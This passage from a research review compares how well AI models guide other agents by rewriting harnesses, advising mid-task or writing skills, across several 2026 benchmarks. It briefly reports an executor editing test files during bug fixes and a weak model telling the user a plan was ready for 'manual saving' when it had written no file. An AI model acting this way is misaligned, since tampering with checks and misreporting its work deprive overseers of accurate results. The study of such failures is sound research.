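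Skill at a particular kind of work is less predictive of how well a model guides. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a newer and harder version of the command-line test, Sol passes 34.4 percent of the tasks, Terra 20.8 percent and Sonnet 5 14.6 percent, each in its maker's harness. Yet Sonnet 5 was a better guide than Terra and about as good as Sol. Huang and colleagues' skill study also found that a model's own score on the tasks was a poor way to choose a guide.

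### Five releases in eight months

Ursekar and colleagues then tested older models as guides, to see whether newer releases do better. They used five versions of Claude Opus (4.5 to 5) and five of GPT (5.1 to 5.6 Sol), released between November 2025 and July 2026. Each family rewrote the OfficeQA harness while working in one coding harness and the GAIA harness while working in two, giving six series. In all six, the newest release beat the oldest by more than chance would explain, and the rank correlation between release order and gain ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

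With five releases, a correlation of 0.90 means two neighboring releases swapped places and the rest were in order. A single series would reach at least 0.90 by chance about 4 percent of the time. The six series share models and tasks, so they are not six independent tests, but chance is still unlikely to explain all six results.

This supports the claim that more capable guides are better on average, if release date is a fair stand-in for capability. It does not support the claim that each new release guides better than the last, because at least one series includes a release that did worse than its predecessor. With three runs per release, that dip could be noise. Both tasks also began with a weak harness, and GAIA's was a stub that could not answer any question. The series therefore shows that newer models are better at building a working agent, but it doesn't test whether they are better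 at improving a good one.

### Starting from a better harness

To test that, Ursekar and colleagues repeated the whole comparison on GAIA and Terminal-Bench with three starting harnesses each, for another 180 runs.

| Starting harness | Its score (%) | Mean normalized gain | Top guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA: stub | 0.0 | +0.310 | Claude Opus 5 |
| GAIA: OpenCode | 47.5 | +0.163 | Claude Opus 5 |
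| GAIA: research agent | 59.6 | +0.023 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Terminal-Bench: stub | 0.0 | +0.309 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Terminal-Bench: simple loop | 24.1 | +0.132 | Claude Opus 5 |
| Terminal-Bench: OpenCode | 38.0 | +0.019 | Claude Sonnet 5 |

Normalized gain adjusts for the smaller room for improvement, so a ceiling effect alone doesn't explain the drop. The drop is even steeper in percentage points. On GAIA, the average guide added 31 points to the stub, 8.6 to OpenCode and less than 1 to the research agent.

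Ursekar and colleagues conclude that the ranking of guides depends on the starting harness, since the top model on Terminal-Bench changes. But Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 5 there is tiny, at 0.35 to 0.32 from the stub, and both gained about 0.03 from OpenCode. The gap was larger with the GAIA research agent, where Opus 5 still gained 0.13, or about 5 points, while Sonnet 5, Kimi K3 and Sol gained between roughly zero and 0.04. Terra made the agent worse in all three coding harnesses, by about 2.4 points on average. So for someone who already has a good agent, a weak guide may do slight harm and only the strongest may be worth paying for. That rests on one benchmark, since no guide improved the strongest starting harness much on Terminal-Bench.

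That Terminal-Bench harness was not very good, either. It was a slower build of OpenCode that timed out on 45 of 111 attempts, compared with 9 for the standard version, which scored 60.7 percent. Matching the standard version's score would have required a normalized gain of 0.37. Unless the test's setup prevented the guides from changing the slow part, they missed a large and fairly ordinary fault.

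A similar pattern appears when the executor varies. *HarnessX* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to rewrite harnesses for several executors and improved scores for 14 of 15 combinations of executor and benchmark, but executors with higher starting scores gained less. One explanation in the paper is that the failures that remain at a high score tend to be specific to single tasks, so no general change to the harness will fix them.

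Rewriting a harness can sometimes help a lot even when the original is good. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, started with a well-engineered harness for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 when it could rewrite the harness while playing each game, and 43.3 when it could only revise its play. However, each rewrite had to work only for the game in progress.

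### What the gains cost

A guide can raise a score by having the executor do more work on each question. In one OfficeQA run, Opus 5 had the executor answer each question three times in parallel and merge the answers, and later versions raised this to as many as six answers. Its OfficeQA harnesses used an average of about 1.8 million tokens per attempt, and Sol's used about 0.5 million. On three of the four tasks, harnesses with larger gains tended to use more tokens (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.82). On GAIA, Sol nearly matched Opus 5's gain with less than a quarter of the tokens, so someone paying for those tokens might prefer Sol as the guide.

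Wang and colleagues compared rewriting the harness with spending the same budget on repeated runs of the original agent. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, with each of three models serving as both guide and executor. When the models could not see test results, making five attempts and letting the model choose the best raised the average score from 68.2 to 72.3 percent, while rewriting the harness lowered it to 67.4 percent. When the models rewrote harnesses using test results from one set of tasks, the average gain on new tasks was zero.

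HarnessOpt-Bench has no comparison of this kind, so part of Opus 5's lead may come from adding repeated attempts. These can't explain the whole lead, because Opus 5 also led on BrowseComp-Plus, where token use and gain were unrelated. A higher average also doesn't mean that an agent can solve new problems. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes an improved harness that solved fewer hard questions than the original when both had many tries.

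The guides also had no limit on their own computing. Among runs with the same guide, coding harness and task, those that used twice as many output tokens gained no more (a difference of −0.005, with a 95 percent interval from −0.055 to 0.029). This suggests that using somewhat more tokens doesn't help a given guide, but it doesn't show how Opus 5 would compare with Terra if both used the same amount of computing.

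On every task, the guides that edited more parts of the harness tended to gain more. Ursekar and colleagues listed eight parts, such as the prompt, the step limit and the way the agent searches. Opus 5 edited all eight in every OfficeQA run, while Terra edited about half. Guides rarely studied failures closely, and they asked for a full log in only 7 of the 180 runs. By contrast, *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) reports that the quality of the diagnosis was the main bottleneck in its own system, and that the guide did better with raw logs than with summaries. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that short summaries of each result may have been enough for their tasks.

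### The same harness with another executor

A harness written around one executor may not suit another. Ursekar and colleagues ran all the submitted harnesses with two other executors per task. On OfficeQA, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench, every guide's harnesses kept only part of their gain. On OfficeQA, for example, the Opus 5 harnesses gained 0.67 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the original executor, but 0.46 with Grok Build 0.1 and 0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini.

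GAIA was different because its stub fails with every executor, so any working harness counts as a gain. Even there, all nine of Sol's harnesses scored zero with Grok Build 0.1, which rejected their requests. A single unsupported setting can cause that kind of failure, and a programmer might fix it in minutes. When Ursekar and colleagues averaged over all three executors, the same guide still won in each of the seven pairs they had told apart, and they could now tell an eighth pair apart. The better guides' advantage therefore didn't come only from the quirks of one executor.

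### Nine guides in Evo-Bench

Evo-Bench, also from August 2026, tests the same question with more guides and fewer runs. Huang and colleagues had nine models rewrite one harness for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with up to 20 rounds of testing over 48 hours. The starting harness had tools for running commands and submitting an answer. It scored 29.7 on 448 hidden tasks in web search, office work and general assistance.

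| Guidance gain (points) | Overall | Search | Office | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.6 | 32.8 | 3.2 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.1 | 34.8 | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.8 | 33.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.8 | 24.6 | −0.6 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 11.7 | 21.9 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.7 | 23.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4 | 22.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 9.0 | 22.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
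| Gemma-4-31B | 6.2 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Two of the leading models of the time came first and a small open model came last, which agrees with HarnessOpt-Bench. The order in between follows capability only loosely, with Qwen3.6-27B, another small open model, slightly ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7 Code. Each guide had only one run, and when one guide tested the same code three times, the scores spanned 2.2 points. Gaps of half a point are therefore too small to rank the guides, but the 10-point gap between Sol and Gemma is much harder to attribute to chance.

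Most of the gain came from search, which accounts for about 13 of Sol's 16.6 points. The starting harness had no search tool, and the guides built one. On office work, where the starting harness already did fairly well, no guide added more than 3.3 points. Harnesses that people had built for the three kinds of work scored 47.5 overall, slightly above Sol's 46.3.

The choice of tasks may favor the top-ranked models. The Evo-Bench team used 12 harnesses written by Sol, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 to select tasks, keeping those on which better harnesses scored higher. Three of those four models were also guides in the final test, and they took the top three places. They may be the best guides, but the test would be more convincing if the team had also used other models' harnesses to select the tasks.

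A run cost over $500 with Sol as the guide, less than $40 with GLM-5.2 or Qwen3.7-Max, and less than a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For a company whose agent handles a few hundred requests a month, GLM-5.2, with its 13.8 points, could easily be the better purchase.

### Keeping the best version

Some guides found a good harness but submitted a worse one. In Evo-Bench, Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 on the validation tasks in round 10 but submitted a later version that scored 45.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro peaked at 46.5 in round 3 but submitted a version that scored 42.6. Kimi K2.7 Code went back to its best version. Part of the difference between guides may therefore come from failing to keep track of the best version, which a few lines of code could fix for any guide.

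*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) found the same weakness on ARC-AGI-3. In each of 27 trials, a model built a harness for itself from almost nothing and then revised it twice. The first harnesses ranged from useless to nearly perfect, but the two revisions added only 2.8 points on new games, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 7.4. No model chose to leave a harness unchanged. Picking whichever of the three versions had scored best on the practice games would have raised the gain to 4.5 points.

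That rule works, but the best of several noisy scores will usually be too high. In 115 of the 162 HarnessOpt-Bench runs with a validation score, the score on the hidden tasks was lower than the best validation score, though the hidden tasks may also have been a little harder. Lehmann and Vahdati's harnesses gained 8.4 points on the practice games, three times as much as on the new ones. A team that measures its agent's improvement on the tasks it used for tuning will usually overstate it.

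### Free search and fixed procedures

HarnessOpt-Bench and Evo-Bench leave most of the search to the guide, which decides what to inspect, what to change and when to stop. This freedom may explain the gap between strong and weak guides. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* cites earlier work in which a strong enough guide did better when it organized the search itself than when it followed fixed steps.

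Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, found almost no difference between guides that follow a fixed procedure. Software first sorts the evidence about each failure into types, and the guide then proposes edits and predicts their effects. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed 18.5 percent of bugs in Go code with the starting harness, 34.2 percent with harnesses written by GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, and 35.6 percent with those written by the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

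The test covered one executor and one language, and its scores are uncertain by about 9 points, so a moderate difference between the guides could have gone unnoticed. The executor's main fault was editing test files, which makes the grader reject even a correct fix. Across all the languages, it had previously done this on 81 percent of the bugs it newly solved. The instruction against it, "never modify test files", is simple enough that a 20-billion-parameter model can write it as well as a larger one can.

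## Advice given while the agent works

An executor can work alone until it reaches a hard point, then consult an advisor, a second and usually stronger model that reads what has happened so far and replies with advice. The advisor can respond to the actual problem, while whoever writes a skill or edits a harness usually finishes before the task starts and has to guess what will go wrong. If a more capable guide has an advantage anywhere, it should be here, and the few experiments that swap one advisor for another mostly support this. But the timing of the advice and training for the advisor's job may matter as much as which model gives it.

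In Anthropic's version, a consultation has four steps:

1. The executor calls the advisor the way it would call a search tool. It can't phrase a question, because the call carries no text.
2. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole transcript, including the instructions, the tool calls and their results.
3. The advisor, which has no tools of its own, writes a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long.
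4. The executor reads the advice and carries on. It remains free to disregard it.

This reverses a common design in which a large model divides a job among smaller ones. The reversed design can save money because the expensive model writes only a few hundred tokens at a time.

Anthropic published results for this arrangement in April 2026. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software bugs in nine programming languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher with Claude Opus 4.6 as its advisor than it did alone, and cost 11.9 percent less per task. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long web searches, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 percent alone and 41.2 percent with advice from Opus. Haiku with its advisor still scored 29 percent below Sonnet alone, whose score works out to about 58 percent, but it cost 85 percent less.

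Haiku's gain is much too large to be chance. Sonnet's 2.7-point gain is harder to interpret, because Anthropic changed more than the advice. Sonnet could reason before acting when it worked without advice, but not when it was advised. The advised Sonnet also had an extra prompt written for coding tasks. Turning off reasoning may have lowered its score, and the prompt may have raised it, so the gain can't be attributed to the advice alone.

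Neither result shows that a stronger advisor beats a weaker one, since Opus 4.6 was the advisor in every run. Haiku might have gained as much from Sonnet's advice, or gained something just from pausing for a review. A newer figure in Anthropic's *Claude models explained* has the same limitation. With Claude Fable 5 as its advisor, Sonnet 5 comes within 10 percent of Fable 5's own score on SWE-bench Pro, another software benchmark, at 63 percent of the price. Anthropic clearly expects the advisor's capability to matter. Its tool rejects any pair in which the advisor is less capable than the executor, and according to its documentation, the benefit shrinks as the executor approaches the advisor's level. This expectation is reasonable, but testing it requires comparing different advisors.

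### Changing the advisor

*PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agents that are split into a planner and an executor, includes a simple version of that test. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the executor, the pair scored about 30 percent when the same model also planned, and about 50 percent when the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro planned. Keeping the weak planner and upgrading the executor to Gemini 2.5 Flash left the score at about 30 percent. In this case, upgrading the guide helped more than upgrading the executor, which is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues advise for skills. However, a planner decides how to approach the whole task, which is a larger share of the work than writing a skill file. The models are also old.

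*AdviSD* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as advisors to an agent that was itself running Sonnet 4.6. Neither advisor was trained for the role. The agent did better with Sonnet's advice on all six measures, by 2.5 to 15 points, though the smallest gaps are about the size of the noise.

The most carefully controlled test concerns CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (Chong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite a kernel over several generations to make it correct and fast. In each generation, a debugger, a code analyzer and a profiler report on the current version. A model turns the reports into a plan, and a model then writes the new code. Chong and colleagues froze the programs at each generation and changed only what went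 into the next step. This avoids a weakness of Lin and colleagues' study, in which each guide's edits altered the logs it later received.

Two weaker models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-30B, succeeded more often with a stronger model's plan than with their own. The gain was larger when the stronger model came from the same family, as when DeepSeek-R1 planned for DeepSeek-V3.2. Chong and colleagues suggest that models with similar training can use each other's plans more easily. The examples come from only two families, so the pattern is tentative. If it holds more widely, the best advisor for a given executor may be a larger model from the same family, even when another company's model ranks higher. Anthropic paired Claude models with other Claude models, so its results may already include some of this benefit.

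Chong and colleagues also tested whether a plan's content matters or only its added length. Replacing the plan with an empty template of the same length hurt the weaker models and made little difference to the stronger ones. Plans based on reports about the wrong program hurt every model. Asking for a plan without supplying any reports gave worse results than not asking for one. Even a capable advisor probably needs to see what has happened before it can give useful advice.

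A larger experiment seems to contradict this. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) tested all 81 pairings of nine models as planner and solver on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the nine, was the worst planner. As solver, Opus answered 31.7 percent of the questions correctly when it was also the planner, and 74.3 percent when the planner was Ministral 3 8B, a small and cheap model. The second score was the highest of all 81 pairings.

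Judging by the logs, this happened because Opus often answered from memory instead of passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. In seven of the nine pairings with Opus as planner, the logs include a note that the solver was never called. This is a risk for anyone connecting two models, but it is little evidence about the quality of Opus's plans, because Opus mostly didn't hand any over. A harness that prevents the planner from answering would remove the problem, and Anthropic's tool is designed to do this.

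Hua and colleagues ran a similar comparison on math problems, where one model answers and another criticizes the answer. When Opus answered, the scores stayed within 2.9 points of each other across all nine critics. But the best pairing scored 98.8 percent, so the critics had almost nothing left to correct.

### Asking at the right moment and using the answer

An advisor can only help if the executor consults it, and according to Anthropic, executors tend to ask too rarely, especially on coding tasks. When Haiku 4.5 had not asked during its first turn, a short reminder raised its pass rate by about 7 points. The same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered Opus's pass rate. On tasks where the executor would normally first ask at the seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had too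 little context by then to give useful advice. Haiku's gain and this drop are both larger than the 2.7 points Sonnet gained from having an advisor on SWE-bench Multilingual.

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a small controller called ARIA, rather than the executor, to decide when to consult the advisor. The executor is Gemini 3 Flash and the advisor is Gemini 3.1 Pro. ARIA can request advice before each new instruction to the executor, when progress stalls, and just before the executor submits its work. It is a lookup table of 24 situations, defined by how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output shows an error, and whether the executor has already received advice. ARIA learns from practice tasks, with a reward for each success and a small penalty for each consultation.

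They measured the result as a share of the gap between the two models:

gap recovered = (S(with advice) − S(executor alone)) ÷ (S(advisor alone) − S(executor alone))

On SWE-bench Verified, ARIA recovered (48 − 18) ÷ (62 − 18), or 68 percent, of the gap. It recovered 44 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 81 percent on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a telecom company. In each case, ARIA cost less than half as much as having the advisor do all the work.

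The table compares different ways of deciding when to consult the same advisor. Except where noted, each attempt could include up to four consultations.

| Success rate (%) | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| Advice once, at the start | 24.0 | 24.0 | 70.0 |
| Advice at random moments | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| A model in the harness decides | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
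| Advice at every opportunity | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| Fixed rules based on Anthropic's guidance | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| Learned timing (ARIA) | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Advisor does the task itself | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the same advisor raised scores by 6 to 30 points, depending on when it was consulted. Random timing scored 20 points below learned timing. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the amount of advice doesn't explain it, since random timing used 2.5 consultations per attempt and learned timing used 2.8. Fixed rules scored 6.7 points below learned timing, which could be due to chance because there were only 50 tasks, each tried three times. When a model in the harness decided the timing, it consulted the advisor only 0.4 times per attempt, and usually late.

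Some of ARIA's advantage comes from the limit of four consultations. An agent that asks at every opportunity uses them up early, while ARIA saved more than half of its consultations on SWE-bench for the final check. When Sowietzki and colleagues allowed ten consultations, asking at every opportunity scored 54.7 percent, higher than ARIA, but cost $27.81 for the test set, compared with ARIA's $22.09. On τ²-bench, the extra advice lowered the score. So learned timing seems more useful for saving money than for getting the best possible result.

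Much of the advice went unused. Sowietzki and colleagues had a model identify the main cause of each failed attempt. On SWE-bench Verified, it attributed 58 percent of ARIA's failures, or about 45 of the 150 attempts, mainly to ignored advice. People who checked a sample confirmed that the executor had received relevant advice and not acted on it. (Weak executors similarly drop stored skills partway through a task.) Following the advice would not have rescued all 45 attempts, because the pair would then have scored 78 percent, well above the 62 percent that the advisor scored alone. But a better advisor would do little for those attempts unless its advice were also harder to ignore.

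The problem varies by task. On τ²-bench, the executor ignored less than 7 percent of the advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) likewise reports that executors followed most advice at least in part. It also reports that the most useful advice depended on the executor. On a set of search tasks, one executor benefited most from suggestions about what to search for, and another from being told to answer with the evidence it already had. An advisor that doesn't know its executor's habits could easily give it advice better suited to a different executor.

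*Ask Your Advisor* tested only one pair of models, with the executor set to low reasoning effort and the advisor to high. It shows how much results can depend on timing when the advisor stays the same, but not whether a stronger advisor would recover more of the gap.

### Small advisors trained for the job

An advisor can learn an executor's habits through training. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had small open models from the Qwen family write advice for a larger model that they could not change. The larger model attempted the task with this advice, and its score was the advisor's reward. Reinforcement learning then made the advisor more likely to give the kinds of advice that had led to high scores.

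One of the tasks was to work out a person's taxes from the official filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8 percent right alone and 52.0 percent with advice from an untrained advisor. After training, the same advisor raised the score to 76.8 percent. Asawa and colleagues then gave this advisor to GPT-5.2, a much stronger model that wasn't used in the training, and its score rose from 67.2 to 85.6 percent. The advisor was far smaller than the model it helped, so useful advice evidently doesn't have to come from a more capable model. The test had only 25 cases, all from the easiest level, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

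Training had a similar effect on advice about fixing bugs efficiently. With an untrained advisor, the executor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, took an average of 13.7 steps instead of 19.1, but the share of bugs it fixed fell from 61.2 to 52.6 percent. With the trained advisor, it took 14.4 steps and fixed as many bugs as it had alone. The advice was vague before training but became specific to the next step, for example encouraging the executor to search for text within files instead of listing folders.

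Training an advisor helps only if it has something to learn. Training brought no significant gain on MATH-500, a set of math problems that the executor already handled well. Advisors did best where the executor lacked information that general ability could not supply. In one test, each of five users wanted reviews of a particular length but never stated it. The advisor learned the lengths from the rewards alone and scored 0.94 out of 1.

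Koyluoglu (2026), in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, trains the advisor on the executor's past mistakes instead. The advice comes before the executor starts, but the advisor writes it afresh for each task:

1. A strong model studies the executor's failures on practice tasks, and the system sorts them into a fixed list of errors and remedies.
2. The executor tries every practice task under several strategies, to find out which works best on which task.
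3. A "teacher" that sees the correct answers and the logs writes the advice that would have helped.
4. A small model learns to write that advice from the task alone.

The main test used a financial research agent made by Samaya AI, Koyluoglu's employer. The agent already led the public leaderboard of FrontierFinance, a set of 220 research questions. An advisor with 8 billion parameters raised its score from 52.9 to 56.6 percent. Without an advisor, the agent scored 56.0 percent at high effort, and the advised version cost 37 percent less than that. In a simulated online shop, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the executor, advice raised the share of fully correct purchases from 3.8 to 23.2 percent. Some of the useful advice simply repeated the color and size from the customer's instructions to show the executor which buttons to click.

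Training can therefore make more difference than size in some cases. It moved GPT-4.1 mini's tax score by almost 25 points with the advisor's size unchanged, while replacing Qwen3-8B with Sonnet 4.6 in *AdviSD* moved scores by at most 15 points. This comparison is loose because the tasks differ. A fair test would compare a trained small advisor with a leading model advising the same executor, ideally with access to the same practice results. Neither Asawa and colleagues nor Koyluoglu reports such a comparison in their main tests. Koyluoglu's method also still relies on a strong model to diagnose the failures and help write the advice, but only once, during training. The small model then passes on what the strong model found.

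### Changing a single sentence

In all of these experiments, changing the advisor also changes the course of events, so it is hard to say how much depended on the words themselves. In *Guides That Cause Actions*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the words by replacing a single sentence and looking only at the next action.

Gan and colleagues used recordings of successful web tasks, such as finding a shop's best-selling product of 2022. Each step has a screenshot, a record of the earlier steps, the correct action and a one-sentence instruction, for example to open the Bestsellers report from the Reports menu. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to write the instruction and then choose the action. Because a language model generates each part of its output from what comes before, they could supply the instruction themselves and have the model complete only the action. They did this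 at 1,220 steps.

| Sentence placed before the action | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| None (the model writes its own) | 0.422 |
| The model's own sentence, put back in | 0.422 |
| The correct sentence | 0.684 |
| The correct sentence, reworded to avoid the button's label | 0.554 |
| A correct sentence from a different step | 0.055 |

Every row uses the same model, screenshot and history, so only the sentence can account for the differences. Putting the model's own sentence back in changed nothing, so the intervention itself doesn't affect the score. Because each test stops after one action, an early mistake can't spread to later steps, as it would in a live run.

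With the mismatched sentence, the model's accuracy fell from 42 percent to under 6 percent because it followed the wrong instruction, even though it still had everything it needed to choose as well as before. This is the opposite of the problem that Sowietzki and colleagues found. This executor had learned to follow the sentence it was given, good or bad, so the quality of the guidance determined most of its performance.

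The 26-point gain from a correct sentence should be interpreted more cautiously, because a sentence that names the right button nearly gives the answer, and some of the gain may be copying. When Gan and colleagues had the sentences reworded to describe the button by its function, half of the gain remained, so the model was using the meaning as well as the label. But the reworded sentence still points to the right button, so the 0.684 is better read as the most that perfect directions could achieve with this executor than as what a stronger advisor would deliver. On nearly a third of the steps, the executor's action didn't match the recorded one even with correct directions.

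Real advisors fall well short of perfect directions. Three models, shown the screenshot and the correct action but not who had written each sentence, rated 81.5 percent of the correct sentences useful, compared with 51.0 percent of those from the tuned 9B model and 41.4 percent of those from GPT-5.5, a far more capable model in general. The tuned model's lead is no surprise, since it had trained on about 3,000 steps from the same kinds of websites and GPT-5.5 had seen no examples. The lead fits the results for trained advisors, but it comes only from ratings of text, although these judges knew the correct action and so had an easier job than those who had to predict which skill would work. Gan and colleagues did not have the tuned model act on GPT-5.5's sentences, which would have measured how much the difference between the two guides affected its performance.

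## The same guidance given to weak and strong agents

People who publish a skill can't choose which model will read it. Cheng and colleagues found 124,425 skill records on two public registries in August 2026, and a very large or very small model may load any of them. If the same text helps one executor and hurts another, the ranking of guides may depend on which model follows their guidance. Testing this means keeping the guidance fixed and changing only the executor.

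In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same human-written skills for 607 tasks, one skill per task. The tasks cover engineering problems, office documents and requests from software developers. The researchers put the whole skill in the prompt, so no model could fail by never opening it, as weak models often did in Lin and colleagues' runs. They sorted the models by their scores without skills into three weak ones (Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-flash), two moderate ones (GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two frontier ones (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5).

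Across all 607 tasks, every model gained a little, with no clear pattern by capability. The paper's headline result comes from 103 of those tasks, where the frontier models gained 29.2 points on average and the weak models gained 1.2. On those 103 tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna gained 31.1 points and Gemma-4-E4B lost 8.8.

### A gap that selection helps to create

Yang and colleagues picked the 103 tasks partly by looking at that gap. A task qualified if it met two conditions:

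frontier gain ≥ 10 points

frontier gain − weak gain ≥ 10 points

If the frontier models already passed a task without the skill, the moderate models could meet the conditions instead. The researchers also dropped tasks that the weak models mostly passed with the skill. Selecting tasks this way guarantees that strong models will have gained more on them. Each model ran each task only once with the skill and once without, so a task could easily make the list by luck.

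Suppose, as an extreme case, that the skills do nothing and all seven models pass every task half the time. The rule would still select about a third of the tasks, and on these the frontier models would appear to gain 38 points and the weak ones to lose 10. Real tasks are more predictable than coin tosses, and the rule selected only 17 percent of them, so luck probably had a smaller effect. But the reported 28-point gap is not an estimate of how much better strong models use skills in general.

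Later in the study, Yang and colleagues partly checked this by rerunning the weak models on the 103 tasks with the same skills. Gemma-4-E4B's score rose from 2.9 to 10.4 percent with no change in the setup, which cuts its loss from 8.8 points to 1.3. The other two weak models scored about the same as before. The researchers did not rerun the frontier models, whose gains the selection rule inflates most directly.

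### Tasks chosen without looking at the gains

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) built 842 tasks from published skills without regard to which models gained from them. It ran eight models in the same harness and counted a task as complete only if the result met every requirement. Skills raised Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate from 21.7 to 40.9 percent, a gain of 19.2 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 6.8 to 12.6 percent, a gain of 5.8 points. The paper concludes that strong models turn skills into finished work far more effectively than weak ones.

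Much of that difference comes from the scoring. Counted one requirement at a time, all eight models gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points, and Opus and Haiku gained almost the same (5.9 and 5.7). Suppose a task has five independent requirements:

chance of meeting all five = (chance of meeting one)⁵

Opus's rise from 79.8 to 85.7 percent per requirement would then increase its complete results from 32 to 46 percent, while Haiku's rise from 64.3 to 70.0 percent would increase its complete results from 11 to 17 percent. Nearly equal improvements per requirement would thus produce gains of 14 and 6 points in complete results. The gains in the published scores also appear similar across models when measured as odds, meaning complete results divided by incomplete ones. Skills multiplied the odds by between 2.0 and 2.7 for all eight models, with the largest increase for Qwen3.5-397B, one of the two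 weakest.

Someone who needs finished work still gets more from giving the skill to Opus. The measured gains are probably overstated for every model, though. The team wrote the requirements partly by comparing runs with and without the skill, so an agent without it loses marks for not knowing what the skill demands.

Cheng and colleagues tested three models in each of three harnesses on 87 SkillsBench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. Skills helped in all nine combinations.

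| Pass rate (%) without → with skills (gain) | Codex | OpenClaw | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 42.2 → 54.0 (+11.9) | 30.7 → 47.9 (+17.2) | 24.1 → 43.7 (+19.5) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1 → 44.4 (+10.3) | 35.6 → 50.2 (+14.6) | 36.4 → 48.3 (+11.9) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.3 → 6.9 (+4.6) | 3.5 → 17.2 (+13.8) | 13.4 → 24.5 (+11.1) |

GPT-5.5 gained more from skills than Qwen3.5-27B in every harness, by 3.5 to 8.4 points. But Qwen's gain varied by 9 points across harnesses, and GPT-5.5 gained most in OpenCode, the harness where it did worst without skills. There it scored 12 points below DeepSeek-V4-Flash without skills but gained more from them. Base capability alone would not have predicted the size of these gains.

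On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others. With only three attempts, chance could produce this pattern, so it is not strong evidence that skills suit some executors and not others. If a skill did nothing and every combination passed a task half the time, the task would still show both increases and decreases about 95 percent of the time.

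The logs give better evidence on single tasks. One task asks for an exam timetable and allows any method, but its skills favor integer programming, an exact but often slow way to find the best solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three attempts without the skills and timed out in all three with them. In one of those timed-out runs, it corrected a wrong formula, then spent its remaining time debugging the search. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the same skills in the same harness. When its solver also stopped early in one run, it switched to a less exact method and checked the files before finishing.

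Such reversals may be the exception. Han and colleagues compared 18 executors on 87 tasks and found that the tasks where skills helped most were largely the same across executors. Agreement between two executors ranged from 38.5 to 95.6 percent, with 50 percent expected by chance. The comparison left out pairs of tasks with similar gains, which removes a lot of noise but probably some real disagreement too.

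### Requirements that weak models had in front of them

One finding by Yang and colleagues doesn't depend on the size of the gap. When a weak model failed one of the 103 tasks despite having the skill, 86 percent of the time it had broken a requirement that the skill already stated. To see why, the researchers read the logs and labeled the first visible failure in each. They found four types, and a task could have more than one:

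- Tool execution (51 tasks): the agent delivers nothing. It stops after a call or two, treats a file format such as xlsx as a tool, or never recovers from an error.
- Instruction following (35 tasks): the agent delivers something but leaves out parts that the skill asks for.
- Context management (28 tasks): the agent mistakes the skill's examples for the task itself, or saves its work in the wrong place.
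- Verification (17 tasks): the output has all its parts, but one of the answers is wrong and the agent never checked it.

The 86 percent probably overstates how often a weak model understood an instruction and then failed to carry it out. An agent that gives up after two tool calls breaks nearly every requirement in the skill, and tool execution was the most common label. Sometimes the skill itself is part of the problem. Gemma-4-E4B received a planning skill that described four functions that did not exist in its tools. The model worked out a plan by hand, reported that the plan was ready for "manual saving", and wrote no file.

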